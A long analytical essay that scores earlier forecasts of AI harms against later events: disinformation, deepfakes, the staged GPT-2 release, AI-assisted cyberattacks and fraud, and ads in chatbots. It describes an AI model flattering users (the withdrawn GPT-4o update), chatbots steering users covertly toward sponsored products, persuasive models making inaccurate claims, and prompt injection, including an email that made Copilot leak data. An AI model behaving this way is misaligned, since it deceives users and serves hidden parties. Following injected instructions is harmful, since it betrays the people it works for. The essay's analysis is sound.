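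The ability therefore exists, and it comes from correlations in ordinary text, as predicted. But these experiments don't measure how many people have lost a job or been stalked because of such a profile. The forecast also concerned the person typing the prompt, while most of the experimental data came from public posts by people who may never have used a chatbot.

The forecast about surveillance relied on a closer precedent. According to the 2021 report, by 2020 language models were detecting up to 95% of the hate speech that social networks removed. A system that learns to recognise hate speech from a few examples can learn to recognise political dissent in the same way if it is given different examples.

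Two disclosures from early 2025 support this prediction. TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 items for a language model that flagged content sensitive to the Chinese government, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described users who used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. Its makers claimed that it sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The targets matched the prediction, but neither disclosure included a count of deleted posts or punished critics, so the evidence shows at most that the harm partly occurred.

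### Cyberattacks and fraud

The cyberattack entry contains two predictions. In the first, the developers of the coding assistant Copilot suggested that such tools might lower the cost of polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its features to escape detection. In 2025, Google's threat intelligence team found an example, a program it named PROMPTFLUX, which prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The team judged PROMPTFLUX experimental and not yet able to break into a victim's network.

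Anthropic reported more serious attacks in 2025. In August it said that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the agent had done 80–90% of the work and that a few of the intrusions had succeeded. Weidinger and colleagues correctly expected coding tools to need less and less human help. But their entry is about writing malicious code, and in these attacks the agent also chose what to steal and carried out much of the operation.

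The second prediction was that fake security reports would distract specialists from real flaws. It was based on an experiment in which cybersecurity analysts believed fake threat reports written by GPT-2, an early language model. Something similar happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026, its maintainers stopped paying rewards for bug reports after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. These reports did take up specialists' time, but the senders mostly wanted the reward money and weren't trying to distract anyone.

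The 2022 paper leaves out the two precedents for fraud that the 2021 report gave. One was that small language models trained on someone's chat history could predict that person's replies with some accuracy. The other was that the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew 120 computer-generated research papers in 2014. The researchers reasoned that bulk email was already nearly free, so language models would mainly make scams more convincing and keep up the conversation after a victim replied.

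Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested the first part in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Personalised emails written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click the link, as did those written by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12%. Automation didn't make the emails more persuasive than the experts' emails, but it made emails of that quality cheap enough to send to everyone.

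The second part has come true as well. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a bot that wrote emotionally fluent messages for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 users a month. Impersonation has partly differed from the forecast, which was that models would imitate a victim's relative or colleague in writing. In May 2025 the FBI warned about criminals posing as senior US officials with messages that included AI-generated voices, and sound was outside the taxonomy's scope. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues consider AI-enabled fraud well documented but find little systematic data on how common it is.

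Weidinger and colleagues mention in half a sentence at the end of the fraud entry that people might use language models to cheat in exams. They don't suggest that cheating would matter more than the entry's other harms, but it may have become the most common of them. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

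### Creative work

Weidinger and colleagues compared the possible harm to creative work with "patent-busting", in which a company develops a drug different enough from a patented one to be legal but similar enough to take its market. They suggested that a language model might similarly take the market for a novel or a song by producing a substitute that copies its style and ideas without infringing copyright. They also noted that patent-busting benefits many people by making drugs more widely available.

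In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) tested whether a model can produce a good enough substitute. Graduates of writing programmes and AI models each wrote short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the researchers only prompted the models, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. When they trained a model further on one author's books, the experts preferred the model's versions, which typically cost $81 per author to produce.

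Evidence of lost income is weaker. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of British novelists, 39% said that generative AI had already reduced their earnings, but authors can't easily tell why a book sold badly. In June 2025, US judge Vince Chhabria took seriously the argument that large numbers of machine-written books could harm the market for human ones. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had offered no meaningful evidence that this was happening.

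The analogy is also imperfect, because a rival drug company can start from published chemistry, whereas the model in the experiment needed the author's own books. Much of the legal fight has therefore been about how companies obtained and copied books for training. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The taxonomy excluded training by design, so it did not cover that part of the dispute.

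### Unequal access

For this risk, Weidinger and colleagues used something closer to a reference class than an analogy. They observed that almost every breakthrough technology benefits people unevenly, and expected poorer and more remote populations to miss out because they lack broadband, hardware or skills. Because this prediction holds for nearly every technology, it is very likely to come true for language models, but we learn little about them in particular from it.

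The prediction of unequal access came true. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the "Global South", and that the gap was widening.

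The mechanism is rated only "partly" because cost has been less of a barrier than the forecast implied. Companies offered free chatbots to anyone with a phone and a connection, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found especially fast growth in adoption in low- and middle-income countries. The more worrying part of the forecast was a feedback loop in which wealthier groups use the models to pull further ahead. Adoption figures can't confirm this because they don't measure what users gained.

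### When does a risk count as "observed"?

The December 2021 report listed disinformation as an anticipated risk, and the June 2022 paper listed it as an observed one. The evidence cited does not include any propaganda campaign caught using a language model between the two publications.

The 2022 discussion relies on three sources about what a model could do, all of which the 2021 report had already cited. The first is a study in which people could not distinguish machine-written fake news from human-written fake news. The second is a policy report on how language models might make disinformation cheaper. The third is a news story about a student whose blog post, written by the GPT-3 model, reached the top of the forum Hacker News. A summary table in the 2022 paper adds a fourth source of the same kind, a technical paper on how someone could make a model slant its output.

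Such evidence could justify the label "observed" if the label meant that the ability exists. But the 2021 report already had nearly all of this evidence and used the label "anticipated", so the change was mainly in the researchers' standard. Unequal access moved from "observed" to "anticipated", although access had not become more equal in those six months.

Measuring the taxonomy's foresight by counting how many "anticipated" risks later became "observed" would give the forecasters credit for a change of label. For scoring, a demonstration counts as evidence about the mechanism, but a harm counts as observed only once someone has been harmed. By that standard, disinformation from language models was still an anticipated harm in June 2022.

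### Harms missing from the list

The taxonomy omits several of the most prominent AI harms of 2025 and 2026 because they were outside its scope. The researchers excluded multimodal systems, which produce fake sexual images and cloned voices, and specific applications, such as companion and therapy chatbots. They also left far-off risks, including loss of control over highly capable AI, to other authors. These omissions aren't errors, but someone who used the taxonomy as a complete checklist in 2022 would have missed all of these harms.

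Other omissions are harder to excuse, including *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The 2021 report came close to identifying this problem when it mentioned a "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a user who brings up a harmful stereotype. But the researchers treated the effect as a problem of prejudice and did not consider what else a chatbot might agree with.

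Another is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI assistant follows them when it reads the text. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

This harm had a close precedent in SQL injection, an attack that has troubled websites since the 1990s. Someone types a database command into an ordinary form, and the site runs it because the program has mixed its own instructions with the visitor's text. Language models also mix instructions and text. The programmer Simon Willison saw the parallel in September 2022, three months after the taxonomy came out, and named the new attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection.

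SQL injection was a good precedent for the harm but not for the remedy. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned in December 2025 that developers who treat prompt injection like SQL injection could expect a complete fix that may never come.

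Helping novices make biological weapons is a borderline case. The 2021 report mentions weapons only in connection with computer code for autonomous ones. The researchers could fairly have thought useful laboratory advice was several years away and therefore out of scope.

Some of the gaps in the list may exist because the workshops brought together researchers from one company. An expert in website security might have thought of SQL injection at once. Green and Armstrong's experts had the same limitation, since an analogy can only help if someone in the group remembers the earlier case.

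### Tools that search for precedents

The 2021 report took most of a year to write, and few product teams can spend that long. Three tools are meant to help by retrieving past harms for someone designing a new system.

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) started from 42,405 articles in four technology publications about social media, voice assistants and virtual reality. A program discarded articles whose titles looked irrelevant. A language model then kept the 2,616 articles that it judged to discuss a harmful consequence, and wrote a short summary of each harm. Users browse these summaries as cards sorted by the part of life affected, such as health or politics. In a check of 50 summaries, 42 were accurate. The sorting was much less accurate, with 38% of articles in the right category.

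Nine computer scientists tried the tool. They listed harms in their own field first from memory, then with a web search, and finally with the tool, which added seven more on average. Six others looked for harms relevant to their current projects, and all found several, usually within 15 minutes. The first study slightly favoured the tool because it always came last, so any idea that occurred to people late counted as its contribution. But participants had moved on only when they ran out of ideas, so the gain in the number of harms listed is probably real. Pang and colleagues counted any harm that already existed or seemed realistic to them, so a longer list may still be a poor forecast.

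Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) present *Farsight*, a tool that warns people of possible harms as they build AI applications. As a designer writes instructions for a language model, the tool converts them into numbers that represent their meaning and finds news reports with similar numbers in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A language model also suggests possible uses, the people affected and the harms they might suffer, all of which the designer can edit.

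While developing the tool, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts. On average, the ten rated "related AI incidents" 3.3 for helpfulness, compared with 4.1 for AI-generated use cases. In a later study with 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. The tool combines past incidents with generated suggestions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

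*RiskLens* is the most explicit of the three about why a past incident should matter. It draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. For each product–incident pair it calculates

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β·similarity + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on one of eight features, such as type of technology or intended users, and 0 if they don't. Each β is a weight learned in training, "similarity" compares the two descriptions, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For a digital wallet, the tool picked out a case where users of a companion chatbot could see other people's private conversations. The two products are very different, but both hold sensitive data that could leak.

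After a study with 21 users, the developers added 13 features, including the failure mechanism. In the retrained model, a match on failure mechanism has a weight of 0.36, while matches on deployment setting, field of application and type of technology have weights of about 0.8 each. A good theory of analogy would give the mechanism the most weight. However, the weights may reflect the training data more than risk, because the model learned relevance from 50,000 ratings by another AI model, GPT-4o.

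GPT-4o also judged the main test. It rated the tool's choice of incident above that of a simple text search in 86% of comparisons, and in 85% for products added over the following 20 months. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 sampled pairs, which supports its ratings, but the test still measures which incident looks more relevant. The 21 users rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using the tool, but there was no control group and no outsider rated the plans.

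None of these studies was designed to check whether the harms people listed went on to occur, so the tools' predictive accuracy is unknown. The data behind *RiskLens* would allow a first test. Researchers could give the tool only the 346 incidents collected up to October 2024 and have it predict harms for products already on the market. They could then count how many of the predicted harms appear among the 1,688 incidents added by June 2026, and compare that with the count for predictions by people who had only a web search.

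## Fake news, deepfakes and the release of GPT-2

Weidinger and colleagues relabelled disinformation as an "observed" risk in 2022, four years after the warning first appeared. The warning grew out of two events. Before the US presidential election of 2016, Russian operatives and others spread false stories through social media, partly with bots (accounts run by software). Then in late 2017, Reddit users began using machine-learning software to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, which people started calling *deepfakes*.

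### A forecast built on 2016

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on both events. The report followed a workshop in Oxford and covered only AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. That gives its forecast an approximate deadline of February 2023, which makes it easier to score than most.

The argument was that a propagandist who wants thousands of convincing messages has to pay people to write them. If AI did the writing, more groups could afford a campaign, and each campaign could be larger and better targeted. The report's scenarios include fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts, and floods of false or distracting material that bury real information. Brundage and colleagues also expected good forgeries to make genuine recordings easier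 to deny. They offered the scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts.

A year later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. The model produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company could imagine, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. It argues that people would have to become more sceptical of text, just as deepfakes require more scepticism about images. Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei worked on both this announcement and the 2018 report, so the second warning was not independent support for the first.

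Reporters made the link to 2016 explicit. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, recalled Russia's false news reports and added, "Writing these stories still needed someone to sit behind a keyboard."

The analogy assumes that the cost of labour had limited the amount of disinformation and that more disinformation would deceive more people. The forecasters had good reason to believe the first claim but little evidence for the second, and Brundage and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how far political bots had shaped opinion. Later research on the 2016 US election made the second claim look weaker. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian government-backed accounts, and they found no relationship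 between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI first published only a small version of GPT-2, then released larger ones in stages so that it could study the risks of each before releasing the next. The four versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of them.

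| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The third version scored 0.65 points higher than the second, but the largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the third. OpenAI gave this small gain as one reason for releasing the largest model. The scores show that the final release added little to the risk, but the third version, released in August, may already have been good enough to deceive people. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples.

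OpenAI staff also looked for misuse by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). They found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing code to do it. The talk had died down by May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This kind of monitoring can detect amateurs but would probably miss a government, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged.

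GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used it to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a US government website, where they made up more than half of all the comments received. He then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. One person with moderate skills could therefore flood a public consultation, though hardly anyone seems to have wanted to.

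Withholding the model probably did not prevent much harm. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students published a similar model before the company released its own. No wave of misuse followed the full release.

Solaiman and colleagues made a second, less famous forecast based on precedent. They compared language models with the DeepFakes app and with LOIC, a simple program for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Both had let unskilled people do things that used to take expertise. The researchers expected misuse of text generators to grow once somebody built an easy-to-use interface, but said the date was hard to predict.

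### The elections of 2024

By 2024 anyone could use such an interface. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts expected the US presidential race to be the "first AI election". The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in campaigns.

Some incidents matched the warnings. In January 2024 a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But researchers who looked for large numbers of such fakes did not find them. Sam Stockwell (2024), at the Alan Turing Institute, counted 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world. They found no deceptive intent in half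 of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive content in the rest cheaply without AI.

These counts leave out private messages and fakes that nobody noticed, and they can't measure how many votes changed. They are still reasonable evidence about scale, because a large amount of public material would have been hard to miss.

### Influence operations

Covert propagandists did use the technology. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network of more than 900 accounts, pages and groups, some of which used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Well-documented cases involving text came later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five campaigns originating in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models, and that none had gained a substantially larger audience by doing so.

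The best evidence on the forecasters' first claim comes from Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025), who studied a website that posed as an American news outlet and spread Russian propaganda. After its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023, they published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles no less persuasive than before. As the forecasters had predicted, AI made propaganda cheaper to produce without making it worse.

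Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an October 2026 OpenAI report on Iranian operatives who invented seven journalists. The operatives used ChatGPT to write the journalists' articles and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them.

### Is supply what limits misinformation?

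Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) explained in advance why the flood might not matter. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* they answered three common fears about generative AI:

- **There will be more misinformation.** There is already far more than anyone could read. Most people see little of it, and the minority who see a lot tend to seek it out because it suits their politics or their distrust of institutions. Extra supply does nothing to raise that demand, and each new item still has to compete for attention.
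- **It will be more convincing.** Propagandists could already make good fakes with ordinary software. They often don't bother, since a real photograph with a false caption works well enough.
- **It will be personalised.** The evidence that tailoring political messages makes them much more persuasive is weak, and a tailored message still has to reach its target.

The 2024 counts and the findings on Twitter in 2016 fit this argument well, but the Iranian operation fits it less well. Simon and colleagues treat supply and distribution as separate, but in the Iranian case better writing may have helped with distribution, because it was good enough to get past editors.

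### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments in which people talk with a chatbot about politics pose a larger challenge. Neither the troll farms of 2016 nor GPT-2 could hold a patient, well-informed conversation with each voter.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with a control group's. Conversations with GPT-4o were about 40% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average.

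Models were persuasive mostly because of the number of factual claims they made in the conversation. Personalisation added less than one point, which supports Simon and colleagues on that question. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) also tested whether chatbots could shift support for candidates in real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of ordinary video advertisements in earlier US elections. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition voters were about 10 points.

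The shifts are large by the standards of political persuasion, but the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations. A campaign would have to find voters who were willing to argue with its chatbot. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and about $100 by conventional methods, but that campaigns could expand the conventional methods much more easily. Distribution therefore still limits persuasion by chatbot, unless people already use the chatbot. In that case the company that runs it already has the audience, and Simon and colleagues' argument is much less reassuring.

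Few people were using chatbots in this way by autumn 2026. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot for information about that year's election. Usage logs also suggest that people ask for facts, such as the date of the vote, much more often than for advice on whom to support.

### The US midterms of November 2026

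AI was much more visible in the 2026 campaign than two years earlier. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. The project thought its total was almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect.

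The advertisements partly match the 2018 scenarios, since they show politicians doing things they never did. But in those scenarios, cheap production let many more groups afford a campaign, whereas the total of $137 million for 220 advertisements suggests that well-funded campaigns were still paying heavily to get them seen.

There is little sign that the advertisements worked. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Republican strategists who, after heavy losses, said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas, though he might have won by more without them. Sarah Kreps, one of the Cornell researchers who had tested GPT-2's credibility in 2019, offered a possible explanation before the vote, telling Axios that left and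 right agree on distrusting AI and want "authenticity, not AI-generated slop" (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos mainly excite a candidate's existing supporters online, which may bring in donations without winning votes.

The other prediction from 2018, that people would dismiss real recordings as fake, may matter more. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that this was the main harm from synthetic media. Experimental support for the prediction is mixed. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a report misinformation regained some support when the evidence was text, but generally not when it was video. These experiments took place before realistic AI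 video became common, so video may now be less effective against false denials.

### The victims the forecasters overlooked

Synthetic media did cause harm on a large scale, mostly to women and girls. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. On the pornography sites it examined, everyone depicted was a woman.

Making such images then took some skill, but simple tools soon made it easy. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own service before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights leaked after 12 days. Anyone could then run the model without the company's safeguards. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 young Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-safety organisation Thorn, about one in 17 said someone had made a fake nude image of them. Around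 the start of 2026, X's chatbot Grok altered photos on request for anyone using the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate came from a sample and did not measure how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

Brundage and colleagues mention the pornographic videos once in their report, as "an early sign of the potential decline of 'seeing is believing'", and note that Reddit and other sites had begun to crack down. They do not discuss the women in the videos as victims. The report's scope does not excuse this omission, because its definition of malicious use includes threats to the security of individuals. But Brundage and colleagues sort threats into digital, physical and political security, and the harm to these women fits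 none of the three well. OpenAI has a better excuse for the same omission, since its announcement was about text.

Others did name the victims. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on the first deepfakes in December 2017 as an abuse of the women shown in them. *Deep Fakes*, which the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron first circulated in 2018, listed sexual exploitation among the main harms, alongside threats to elections and national security. Citron had spent years studying the online harassment of women and the sharing of intimate photos without consent. Someone who started from that precedent, instead of the 2016 election, would look for harm to the person in the picture and not to the voters watching.

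Different factors had also limited the two harms. Political lies were already easy to produce, but their makers lacked an audience. Fake sexual images were in high demand but took skill to produce, and they can hurt someone even if only a few classmates see them. Simon and colleagues' argument about supply therefore doesn't apply to these images.

The scores differ accordingly:

| Question | Political disinformation (Brundage and colleagues; OpenAI) | Sexual deepfakes (Chesney and Citron) |
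|---|---|---|
| Did it occur? | Partly: many attempts, little measured effect | Yes |
| Through the predicted mechanism? | Partly: costs fell, but deception did not clearly rise | Yes |
| At the predicted scale? | No, so far | Not specified |
| At the predicted time? | Partly: fake faces by 2019, documented text campaigns mostly after 2022 | Not specified |
| To the predicted people? | Partly: voters were the targets, but few seem to have changed their minds | Yes |

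### Clark's retrospective

In June 2024 Jack Clark, who by then had left OpenAI for Anthropic, revisited the GPT-2 forecast in *Import AI 375*. Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models released years later. Misuses that had looked "imminent and significant" in 2019 turned out to be further away and, so far, less important. Clark concluded that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology will eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms.

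The first half of that lesson is too generous, because a forecast with no date can never be proved wrong. The second half matches the scores above, and Clark suggests two reasons for the errors. First, the staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few organisations had comparable skills, and misuse spread only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. Second, they had done too little testing. For example, they had evidence on fake news articles but had run no experiment on impersonation.

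Clark also came to think that the staged release had backfired by provoking others to build and publish similar models. Holding GPT-2 back could not have worked for long anyway, because the cost of training it fell, by Clark's rough figures, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 five years later. Simon Willison, in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), put the later cost at about $20.

In Clark's view, the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024 was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, a use OpenAI had not listed. The fake news of 2016 could have suggested it. Some of the best-known examples came from young people in the Macedonian town of Veles, who ran more than 100 websites about US politics, mainly for the advertising revenue. The forecasters drew on the example of Russian propagandists that year but overlooked the Macedonian entrepreneurs. NewsGuard, a company that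 rates news sites, counted 49 AI-written news sites in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later, many of them funded by automated advertising.

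## Social media's business model and advertising in chatbots

The Macedonian websites of 2016 published false stories because advertisers paid for the visits. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, based a forecast about AI on incentives of this kind. In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (2024), they argued that AI shares five features of social media that had harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization.

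### The incentive behind each feature

On their account, early websites sold advertising because they had no easy way to collect tiny payments and their visitors wouldn't subscribe. A site funded by ads earns more the longer people stay, so social media companies put engagement first. Advertising also leads to surveillance, because advertisers want ads tailored to each person, which requires personal data. Virality is another result, since the posts that keep people clicking and sharing are often outrageous or false.

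Lock-in and monopolization have another source. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there and because moving years of posts and photos is hard. Each new member also makes the network more useful to the others, so a few firms come to dominate. The writer Cory Doctorow has described how such a platform tends to treat its users well at first, then exploit them for the benefit of its business customers, and finally keep the value for itself.

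Sanders and Schneier expected companies to put ads into chatbot conversations and target them using chat histories. They also expected AI to fill social media with fake people, and they expected AI companies to make it hard for users to move a personalised assistant to a rival. They gave no dates or figures, so the table leaves out time and scale.

| Prediction | Did it occur? | Through the predicted mechanism? | To the predicted people? |
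|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots will carry ads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ads will covertly bias answers or mislead users | Unknown | Yes, in experiments | Unknown |
| Surveillance | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Virality | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Lock-in | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Monopolization | No, so far | No | – |

### Ads arrive in ChatGPT

Microsoft had put ads into its Bing chatbot in 2023, so this prediction partly extended an existing practice. ChatGPT had no ads, though, and OpenAI seemed reluctant to add them. Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort".

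OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, 2026, on adults in the United States who used ChatGPT free or on the low-cost Go plan. More expensive plans had no ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and free users could opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. The company's stated reason, that ads fund access for people who don't pay, fits the forecast well. Serving those users is also expensive. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's computing costs for 2025 at more than $9 billion, against revenue of $20 billion.

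OpenAI's ad business had an annualized run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, of $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the rate had reached $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. In April it had expected to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. Even if it had earned $83 million in every month since the launch, it would have needed almost $500 million a month from September to December to reach that total.

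On October 21 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries, bringing the total to 89. By then, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In November The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that two outside advertising-technology firms were helping to sell unused ad space.

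### How OpenAI chooses an ad

The more worrying prediction was that users wouldn't be able to tell whether a chatbot mentioned a product because it was a good answer or because someone had paid. OpenAI says it has prevented this by building the ad system separately from the system that writes replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the steps:

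1. Software turns the context of the conversation into search queries and *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's relevance and eligibility, apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction determines the placement and the price.
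5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the reply.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. As an invented example, suppose someone asks for recipes. A meal-kit company bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.9, and a car maker bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. Their scores are 2.7 and 2.0, so the meal-kit company wins and pays $2.22 per click (2.0 / 0.9).

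If this account is accurate, an advertiser's bid can't affect the chatbot's answer. Outsiders can't inspect the code, but they could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the recommendations. That test would miss slower influences, because a company that makes money from shopping conversations has a reason to train its chatbot to start more of them, even if advertisers don't influence any particular reply.

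Other companies have adopted different policies on ads. Google allows ads above and below its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries it also allows ads inside them. Anthropic has promised that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers will not influence its answers. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced ads in 2024 and had begun to phase them out by early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust.

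### Would people notice, and would it work?

There is no good public evidence that payments have changed ChatGPT's answers. Experiments do show what could happen if a company allowed it.

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Among those who saw a version with an advertising disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. Many participants noticed product mentions but didn't think of them as advertising. People rated replies with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it disclosed the ads. A company that put ads inside answers would therefore have a commercial reason to make the disclosure easy to miss.

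*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 participants picked a book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot, and could then keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect. They chose one 22% of the time when the search page moved sponsored books up the list, and 61% of the time when the chatbot argued for them. Most people didn't notice the chatbot's steering. In another version, the researchers warned participants beforehand and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored", but this did not significantly reduce the effect.

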